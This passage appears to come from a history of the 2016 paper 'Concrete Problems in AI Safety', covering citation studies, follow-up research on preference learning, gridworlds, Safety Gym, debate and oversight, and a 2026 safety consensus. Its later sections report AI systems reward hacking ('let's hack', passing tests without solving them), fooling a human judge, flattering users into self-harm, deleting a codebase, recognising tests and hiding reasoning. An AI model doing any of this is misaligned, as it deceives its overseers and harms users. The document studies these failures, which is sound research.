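A simple version would give each participant the opening pages of one document, chosen at random, and compare the responses. It would show which agenda appeals most but not why, because the documents differ in subject, author and style. A better experiment would use short texts written for the purpose, all about side effects and all the same length. Three features would vary independently:

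- whether the text describes a present-day learning system or a machine far more capable than people;
- whether its author works at a leading AI laboratory or at a safety nonprofit;
- whether it ends with an experiment that the reader could run.

This makes eight versions. To avoid deceiving anyone, researchers at both kinds of institution would have to agree to put their names to the texts. If including a proposed experiment made the most difference, that would support the view that *Concrete Problems* succeeded because its content was ready to test. A larger effect from the author's employer would suggest that the paper's ties to the laboratories were more important.

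The main outcome should be something that requires effort from the participant. The organisers could offer everyone a small grant to spend two weeks on the problem, count the applications, and check a year later who was still working on it. If 10% of people applied after reading a text without an experiment and 15% after reading one with it, detecting the difference reliably would take about 680 people on each side. Roughly 1,400 people would be enough for all three features, since every participant helps to test each one. At the 15% response rate of the 2023 survey, the organisers would need to send about 9,000 invitations, half as many as AI Impacts sent that year.

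Even this experiment would measure the tastes of current researchers, most of whom already have opinions about AI safety. Students new to machine learning might be more like the readers of 2016, but they would still have grown up with chatbots. The experiment also leaves out persuasion by colleagues, such as Olah's conversations with 20 people at Google Brain, which may have mattered as much as anything in the text.

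## Citations and laboratory research since 2016

Surveys record what researchers say about safety. Their publications show what they worked on, and sometimes which agenda they had in mind.

### What a citation shows

Many papers cite *Concrete Problems* to explain what AI safety is. Raji and Dobbe, in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), describe it as a commonly cited taxonomy based on a survey of 170 papers. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) calls it a landmark and discusses each of its five problems, but lists topics from other authors, such as containment and value specification, in one sentence. The Future of Life Institute published a guest writer's summary of the paper, although the institute had its own list of priorities. Sodhani (2018), in *A Summary of Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, called it an excellent introduction and still one of the most important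 pieces on the subject.

Such citations show that the paper is well known, but not that anyone took up its problems. Suppose researchers publish 50 papers a year on how well image classifiers handle noisy images. If half of those papers include a sentence about AI safety that cites *Concrete Problems*, it gains 25 citations a year even though nobody has changed what they study. An engineer might also spend years preventing reward hacking without adding a single citation, because the company publishes none of the work.

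Total citations are also a poor way to compare the agendas. Machine learning produces far more papers than mathematical logic, so more papers could cite an agenda written for machine-learning researchers, whatever its merits. Several of the documents exist in more than one version, and an index may count each version separately. MIRI retitled its agent foundations agenda, its machine-learning agenda appeared as both a report and a book chapter, and the priorities article has a January version and a journal version.

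Citation counts are more informative when comparing papers on the same topic. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers and recorded each one's Google Scholar citation count on 27 January 2024. They used the counts to choose two influential papers for each of eight kinds of risk. They wanted papers with concrete methods, which excluded the agendas.

The sixteen papers come from several traditions. The two for undesirable behaviour are MIRI's 2015 paper on corrigibility and the paper by Ring and Orseau that introduced the delusion box. Amodei co-wrote one of the two on unsafe exploration, a benchmark from OpenAI. Andrew Ng and Thomas Dietterich, who both had doubts about the long-term warnings, also co-wrote one paper each. Ng's 2004 paper presents a method for learning from an expert's behaviour, and Dietterich's presents a test of how well image classifiers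 work on corrupted pictures. At least four of the sixteen came out before *Concrete Problems*, so it cannot have inspired them.

### How two reviews sort the field

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed work in November 2023. They also followed the citations of 11 papers they considered highly influential, including *Concrete Problems*, the priorities article and "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning". Russell co-wrote three of the 11, and at least three have a *Concrete Problems* author. Neither of MIRI's agendas is among the 11.

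The review groups *Concrete Problems* with surveys of "well-established areas" and MIRI's machine-learning agenda with surveys of "emerging or hypothetical issues". This fits the two documents' reputations, but the grouping doesn't neatly separate MIRI's work from that of the 2016 authors. The second group also includes *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, which Schulman and Steinhardt co-wrote after *Concrete Problems*.

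The risk categories in *AI Safety for Everyone* build on a scheme that DeepMind's safety team published in 2018, which divides the field into specification, robustness and assurance. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) explains the three using a robot vacuum cleaner. The robot might puncture its bag to collect the same dirt forever (a specification problem), or break a vase because it has never seen one and hasn't learned that vases are fragile (a robustness problem). Assurance covers whether people can understand the robot and switch it off. *Concrete Problems* instead used the broken vase as its standard example of a bad objective, and it had no separate heading for the off switch.

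Only two of the eight risk categories in the 2025 review, unsafe exploration and changing data distributions, closely match headings from 2016. The review spreads reward hacking over several categories and has no category for side effects.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) is a larger study that allows a more detailed comparison. It covers 1,780 safety papers and 1,770 papers from two AI ethics conferences, up to July 2025. One of the two researchers read each title and abstract and assigned up to three categories from a list of risks and a list of remedies. The table matches some of these categories to the agendas.

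| Topic and where it appears in the agendas | Category in the 2026 study | Times used |
|---|---|---|
| Safe exploration (*Concrete Problems*) | Unsafe state and action space exploration | 138 |
| Distributional shift (*Concrete Problems*) | Data distribution shifts | 119 |
| Reward hacking (*Concrete Problems*) | Reward hacking and specification gaming | 97 |
| Scalable oversight (*Concrete Problems*) | Scalable oversight frameworks | 29 |
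| Side effects (*Concrete Problems*) | None for safety papers; "side effects of greedy agent behavior" for ethics papers | 13 |
| Learning what people value (Russell) | Reward modelling and inverse reinforcement learning for human values | 122 |
| Instrumental incentives (MIRI) | Risks from instrumental goals | 120 |
| Decision theory (MIRI) | Decision theory | 74 |
| The off switch (priorities article, MIRI, Russell) | Agent shutdown resistance | 34 |

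The two largest counts for *Concrete Problems* are for the two problems that already had a sizeable literature in 2016. Scalable oversight has the smallest count of any safety category in the table, although its proposed experiment was the easiest to set up. This suggests that ease of testing was not decisive, but the comparison depends on how the categories are drawn. Learning from human feedback, which grew out of the oversight problem, is counted separately, with 78 uses.

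Russell's and MIRI's topics appear nearly as often, although the study probably undercounts MIRI's work because it leaves out the blogs and forums where much of it appears. The most common category of safety risk was "suboptimal modeling choices", with 282 uses, a concern in any kind of machine learning. The categories record only what a paper is about, so finding where its authors got the idea requires looking at the paper itself.

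### Learning from human preferences

The best-known early follow-up to *Concrete Problems* was *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), from OpenAI and DeepMind. Christiano, Leike, Amodei and colleagues trained agents on tasks whose goals are hard to write down as a reward. A person watched pairs of short video clips of the agent and chose the better clip in each pair. A neural network learned to predict these choices, and its predictions served as the agent's reward.

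The network gives each clip a score, R, and converts the scores for clips A and B into the probability that the person prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

If clip A scores 2 and clip B scores 1, the network predicts a probability of about 73% that the person will choose A. If the person chooses B, training lowers A's score and raises B's. Several networks make predictions at once, and the system selects the clips on which their predictions differ most for the person to compare. This is close to the experiment in *Concrete Problems* where an agent has to learn the scoring of an Atari game from a few well-chosen questions.

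A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human comparisons, which one person made in less than an hour. On standard simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons brought performance close to that of ordinary training with the true reward. Results on Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons, were mixed, and the agent never got past the first level of Q*bert. Overall, people judged less than 1% of what the agents did.

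The experiments also produced small examples of reward hacking. When the researchers collected all the comparisons before training rather than throughout it, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to extremely long rallies. OpenAI's announcement describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so a person judging the video could not tell that it wasn't holding the object. *Concrete Problems* had warned of this risk in evaluations based on a quick look.

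"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (Christiano et al., 2017) cites *Concrete Problems* only as one of three sources for the worry that a system's objective may not match human values, along with works by Bostrom and Russell. Its technique came from older research on learning from people's ratings and rankings. Christiano had also written about controlling AI with limited human feedback before *Concrete Problems* was published, so he might well have done this work without it.

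This line of research reached far more people than anything else connected with the agendas. OpenAI applied it to language models in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which Christiano and Schulman co-wrote with others, and then used a similar method to train ChatGPT. It succeeded in large part because it was commercially valuable. Amodei and colleagues had correctly predicted that better methods of oversight would be useful apart from safety.

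### DeepMind's gridworlds and the work on side effects

DeepMind's safety team turned several of the problems into small test environments later in 2017. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues describe eight kinds of environment, each a grid of squares that an agent moves around. The agent can see its reward, but the researchers also score its behaviour with a hidden measure of what they want, so they can detect an agent that earns high reward in the wrong way.

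*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* also describes the side-effects environment, in which the agent has to get from one place to another without irreversibly changing its surroundings. A box blocks the shortest route. The agent can push it into a corner, where nobody can move it again, or take a slightly longer route that keeps the box movable. The visible reward favours the shorter route and does not depend on what happens to the box. Two leading reinforcement learning methods of the time failed to solve the environments satisfactorily.

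Four of the eight topics correspond to headings in *Concrete Problems*: side effects, safe exploration, distributional shift and reward hacking, which DeepMind called "reward gaming". A fifth, about an agent that behaves well only when a supervisor is present, is related to oversight. The other three are interruption, self-modification and adversaries, two of which are closer to MIRI's interests. The introduction cites both MIRI agendas, the priorities article and *Concrete Problems* together as efforts to turn general concerns into technical problems. A reader who looked only for citations of *Concrete Problems* would credit the gridworlds to it alone and overlook the other three documents.

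Krakovna and colleagues, also at DeepMind, similarly drew on more than one source for their conveyor-belt experiments. They cite both *Concrete Problems* and MIRI's machine-learning agenda for the importance of avoiding side effects. Of the five problems, side effects received the most original treatment in 2016. The problem led to a small, connected line of research in which later papers corrected faults in earlier penalties, but this research never grew large enough to have its own category in the 2026 study.

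### Safe exploration and unfamiliar data

Alex Ray, Joshua Achiam and Amodei of OpenAI released Safety Gym, a set of simulated rooms for studying safe exploration, in 2019 with the paper *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. A robot has to reach a goal, press buttons or push a box while avoiding hazards such as fragile vases. Three robots, three tasks and two levels of difficulty make 18 standard environments. The paper refers to *Concrete Problems* and DeepMind's gridworlds as earlier lists of safety problems, and *Concrete Problems* had proposed a suite of environments with varied hazards.

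Ray and colleagues separated the robot's reward from the damage it does. Training should maximize reward while keeping average damage below a limit. A designer who instead subtracts damage from reward has to guess how heavily to weigh it. In an invented example, a reckless robot earns 20 points and hits 60 hazards, while a careful one earns 14 points and hits 20. With a penalty of 0.1 points per hit, the reckless robot scores higher, 14 to 12. The careful robot scores higher only if the penalty exceeds 0.15 points, which the designer can't know in advance. If the designer sets a limit of 25 hits, the training method can raise the penalty automatically until the robot stays within it.

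This simple method of adjusting the penalty kept costs near the limit much more reliably than constrained policy optimization, a more sophisticated method that Achiam had helped to invent. The researchers also counted damage throughout training, not just at the end, because a robot that breaks many vases while learning to be safe has not explored safely. But the robot in Safety Gym is told which events are costly, so the benchmark tests whether it can respect known hazards and doesn't address what to do about hazards that nobody listed.

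An early response to the problem of distributional shift came from outside the big laboratories. In October 2016 Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel published *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. They found that a classifier's highest output probability tends to be lower when the input is unfamiliar or the classification is wrong, so this crude signal can help detect both. They tested it on images, text and speech; *Concrete Problems* had proposed tests on speech and sentiment. The paper's first lines cite *Concrete Problems* on the danger of classifiers that fail silently while reporting high confidence.

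Hendrycks and Gimpel's citation of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is some of the better evidence that the paper influenced people with no tie to its authors' employers. However, the topic was already active, and they also cite work on adversarial examples, inputs designed to fool a classifier, for the same point. *AI Safety for Everyone* selected Hendrycks and Gimpel's paper as one of its sixteen papers based on its citations.

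### Overseeing systems that know more than people

In 2016 the main difficulty in scalable oversight was the time people needed to evaluate a system's behavior. As language models improved, researchers began to worry about answers that a person could not judge even with plenty of time.

Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed one solution in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a person decides which has made the better case. They hoped that a person could judge a single disputed step even when the whole argument was too long or difficult to check. If one system misquotes a document, for example, its opponent can point to the exact sentence.

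In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) tested a simpler form of help. They let people consult an unreliable chatbot on questions that experts could answer reliably but the participants, on their own, could not. The researchers could then compare the participants' answers with the experts'. People with the chatbot did substantially better than the chatbot alone or people without it. The result was encouraging for a very simple method, but the chatbot was not trying to mislead anyone, so the experiment provides little evidence about supervising a deceptive system.

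*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* credits *Concrete Problems* for the term "scalable oversight", and Amodei and Olah worked on both papers. But the newer paper defines the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. This is closer to MIRI's informed oversight than to the problem described in 2016, in which careful inspection takes too much time or money to do often.

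### Reward hacking in frontier models

Reward hacking has had the most obvious revival. Models can now write about their intentions while doing it, which Atari agents could not. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) describes a documented case in which a model looked for weaknesses in how its programming work was scored, wrote "let's hack" and produced solutions that passed the tests without solving the problems. Chatbots can also learn to flatter users because training rewards answers that people approve of. According to the Consensus, loopholes of this kind are a leading concern among evaluation designers.

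Tests before release can miss such behaviour. The Consensus reports that in April 2025 OpenAI's evaluations failed to detect how readily the chatbot model GPT-4o agreed with users. The model then affirmed some users' unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm.

Developers can also read a model's written reasoning for signs of reward hacking, but that reasoning does not always show how the model reached its decision. The Consensus warns that if training puts pressure on the reasoning itself, models may learn to disguise it. For example, a model penalised for every mention of hacking might keep hacking but stop writing about it. The Consensus cites Russell in its discussion of reward hacking but not *Concrete Problems*, so the link to the 2016 paper is thematic.

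Harmful side effects, too, now occur in working software and not only in simulated rooms. The Consensus reports that in July 2025 an AI agent deleted a software company's entire codebase, and gives this as an example of agents taking irreversible actions that their users did not anticipate. It recommends research on sandboxing, which limits the ways an agent can act directly on the world. The link to the 2016 paper is again thematic. The incident fits the paper's definition of an accident well, and sandboxing resembles a remedy in its section on safe exploration, which is to let a system make its mistakes where they can do no harm.

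### What the 2026 Singapore Consensus keeps and adds

The Singapore Consensus is a recent statement of priorities that can be compared with the old problems. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to it, including staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Most of the contributors met in Singapore in May 2026. It covers general-purpose AI and explicitly excludes narrow systems such as self-driving cars.

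| Problem from 2016 | Place in the 2026 Consensus |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Has its own heading, together with unintended consequences |
| Scalable oversight | Has its own heading, now defined as less capable systems overseeing more capable ones |
| Distributional shift | Part of robustness, which includes unfamiliar inputs but gives more space to deliberate attacks |
| Side effects | Mentioned as something a good specification should avoid |
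| Safe exploration | No heading; limits on what agents can do cover some of the same ground |

Most of the new material concerns people who misuse AI and models that respond to being tested. The Consensus discusses cyberattacks, biological weapons, sexual deepfakes and models whose weights anyone can download and modify. It also adds societal resilience, or preparing institutions for failures that are not prevented. *Concrete Problems* mentioned abuse and security as related topics but left them out of its definition of an accident.

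Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, is a more direct challenge to the approach of 2016. The Consensus cites a case in which Apollo Research found so much evaluation awareness in a Claude model that Apollo did not consider its own tests reliable evidence of alignment. Amodei and colleagues had anticipated a version of this problem, warning that a capable agent might recognise a trip wire. Their programme still relied on experiments, which are less useful if a model behaves differently because it is being tested.

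The structure of the Consensus resembles the priorities article by Russell and colleagues more than it does *Concrete Problems*. Its sections on building and running systems cover specification, validation, verification and control, while the priorities article is organised under validity, verification, security and control. The Consensus glossary explains validation as "did I build the right system?" and verification as "did I build the system right?" Russell and Tegmark both sat on the steering committee of the Consensus, and none of the six people who wrote *Concrete Problems* is on its list of contributors. The resemblance doesn't prove that the Consensus drew on the priorities article, because engineers used these terms long before 2015 and the Consensus presents them as a classic safety framework. The article's agenda was too broad to give doctoral students much to work on in 2015,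 but it resembles the plan that governments and companies could agree on a decade later.

The Consensus also reflects Russell's programme and MIRI's concerns. It recommends assistance games as a way for systems to learn goals that people have not fully specified, but notes that people's preferences may be incomplete or change. It treats resistance to shutdown as an early sign of possible loss of control, and its companion report on AI agents lists the ability to interrupt them as one of ten principles.

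### Where the vocabulary came from

"Alignment" is the most widely adopted term from the agendas. Laboratories now have alignment teams and publish alignment assessments. Russell wrote of "value alignment" in 2014, and MIRI used the word in the titles of both its agendas, but it was not a heading in *Concrete Problems*.

But the word's meaning has changed as it spread. A common definition in the Consensus concerns an AI system's "goals, values, and behaviours". The report then explains that scientists do not know what coherent goals or values, if any, existing systems have, so most research in practice tries only to ensure "that AI behaves as intended". This working definition is very close to what *Concrete Problems* means by the absence of accidents. MIRI, by contrast, had wanted guarantees about the goals of a machine that might behave well only until it became powerful. MIRI's vocabulary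 is now often used to describe research in the style of *Concrete Problems*.

*Concrete Problems* did more to establish the term "reward hacking", which it made a standard heading, but researchers had known about the behaviour for years. They already spoke of wireheading, and the delusion box dates from 2011. DeepMind instead used "reward gaming" in its gridworlds and later "specification gaming", and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh combine two of these terms in the name of their category. "Reward hacking" is still the usual term in the Consensus.

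The clearest contribution of *Concrete Problems* to the field's vocabulary is "scalable oversight." Christiano had written about "scalable" control of AI in 2015, but the full phrase spread through *Concrete Problems*, and later papers cite it for the term. "Safe exploration" and "distributional shift" were already in use before 2016, and "side effects" is an ordinary expression that rarely needs a citation.

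Schulman and Steinhardt, who had helped write the 2016 paper, later drew up a different list with Hendrycks and Nicholas Carlini. Their paper, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, replaced the five headings with four: robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. The new list thus adopted the rival word "alignment" as a heading. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) points out that the new list is broader, since systemic safety includes the setting in which a system operates, such as threats to computer security. It presents the two lists as complementary and still introduces the subject with the cleaning robot.

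### The authors after 2016

The paper's authors could also influence safety research in other ways. Amodei led safety work and later all research at OpenAI, then co-founded Anthropic, where he is chief executive. Olah, another Anthropic co-founder, became a leading researcher on interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. Interpretability was not one of the paper's five problems.

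Christiano ran OpenAI's work on aligning language models until 2021 and then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. In 2024 he became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, led much of the training that turned its language models into ChatGPT. He joined Anthropic in 2024 to focus on alignment and left for a new company the following year. Steinhardt became a professor at Berkeley and co-founded Transluce, which builds tools for examining AI systems. Mané left Google and worked on a way to reward contributors to open-source software.

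Most of these people could hire researchers, choose projects and decide which models a laboratory trained. *Concrete Problems* shares authors with the papers on human preferences, debate and Safety Gym, and with Anthropic's paper on oversight. Their citations of it are therefore partly self-citations, and are weak evidence that its text persuaded anyone. Three of its six authors worked at Google Brain when it came out, yet the best-known follow-ups came from OpenAI, where Amodei and Christiano went, and from DeepMind. Research seems to have followed the people more than the institution that had encouraged them to publish.

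The DeepMind work is a better test of the effect of *Concrete Problems*, because none of the paper's six authors wrote the gridworlds or the conveyor-belt experiments. The test is imperfect because Legg and Orseau, who helped write the gridworlds paper, had given detailed feedback on a draft of *Concrete Problems*, and Orseau was studying interruption before it appeared. DeepMind would probably have had a safety team without the paper. *Concrete Problems* more plausibly influenced the choice of topics there, since half of the gridworlds match its headings. Hendrycks and Gimpel's paper is further from the authors' influence, but it concerns a problem that many people were already studying.

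### Existing research under a new name

Some of the apparent growth in safety research since 2016 comes from defining the field more broadly. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched for AI papers with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". The largest group they found deals with noise and outliers, including mislabelled training data. They required each paper to state a need for safe AI, but an otherwise ordinary paper can do that in one opening sentence. They argue for treating AI safety as a continuation of earlier engineering, so their review includes much work whose authors never thought of themselves as safety researchers.

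A reviewer can therefore relabel an existing paper as safety research. Abbeel and Ng's 2004 paper on learning from experts became a safety paper this way, as did work on adapting classifiers to new kinds of data that began before *Concrete Problems*. The review also found that publications increased after 2016, but it attributes part of the growth to the spread of deep learning, which would have led to more research on unreliable classifiers whether or not it was called safety research.

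Some evidence suggests that researchers' motives changed. According to the same review, early research on training safer agents mostly addressed technical difficulties in reinforcement learning, while more recent work is explicitly meant to match machines' rewards to human goals. Researchers may have started choosing different problems, or they may have started introducing the same problems differently. One could test this by following researchers who worked on robustness before 2016 and comparing their later experiments, not their introductions, with those of similar colleagues who never cited the agendas.

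Relabelling existing work as safety research can lead to new questions. A researcher who describes a test for noisy speech as safety research may start to ask what a system should do once it detects the noise, a question on which *Concrete Problems* found hardly any work. The Singapore Consensus, however, warns of "safetywashing", the use of safety to justify research that has no net safety benefit. Its example is methods for overseeing very capable systems, which can also help developers build systems beyond what people can reliably monitor. Amodei and colleagues had recommended research on oversight partly because it would be useful for ordinary machine learning, and that usefulness makes it hard to tell how much of the later work was done for the sake of safety.
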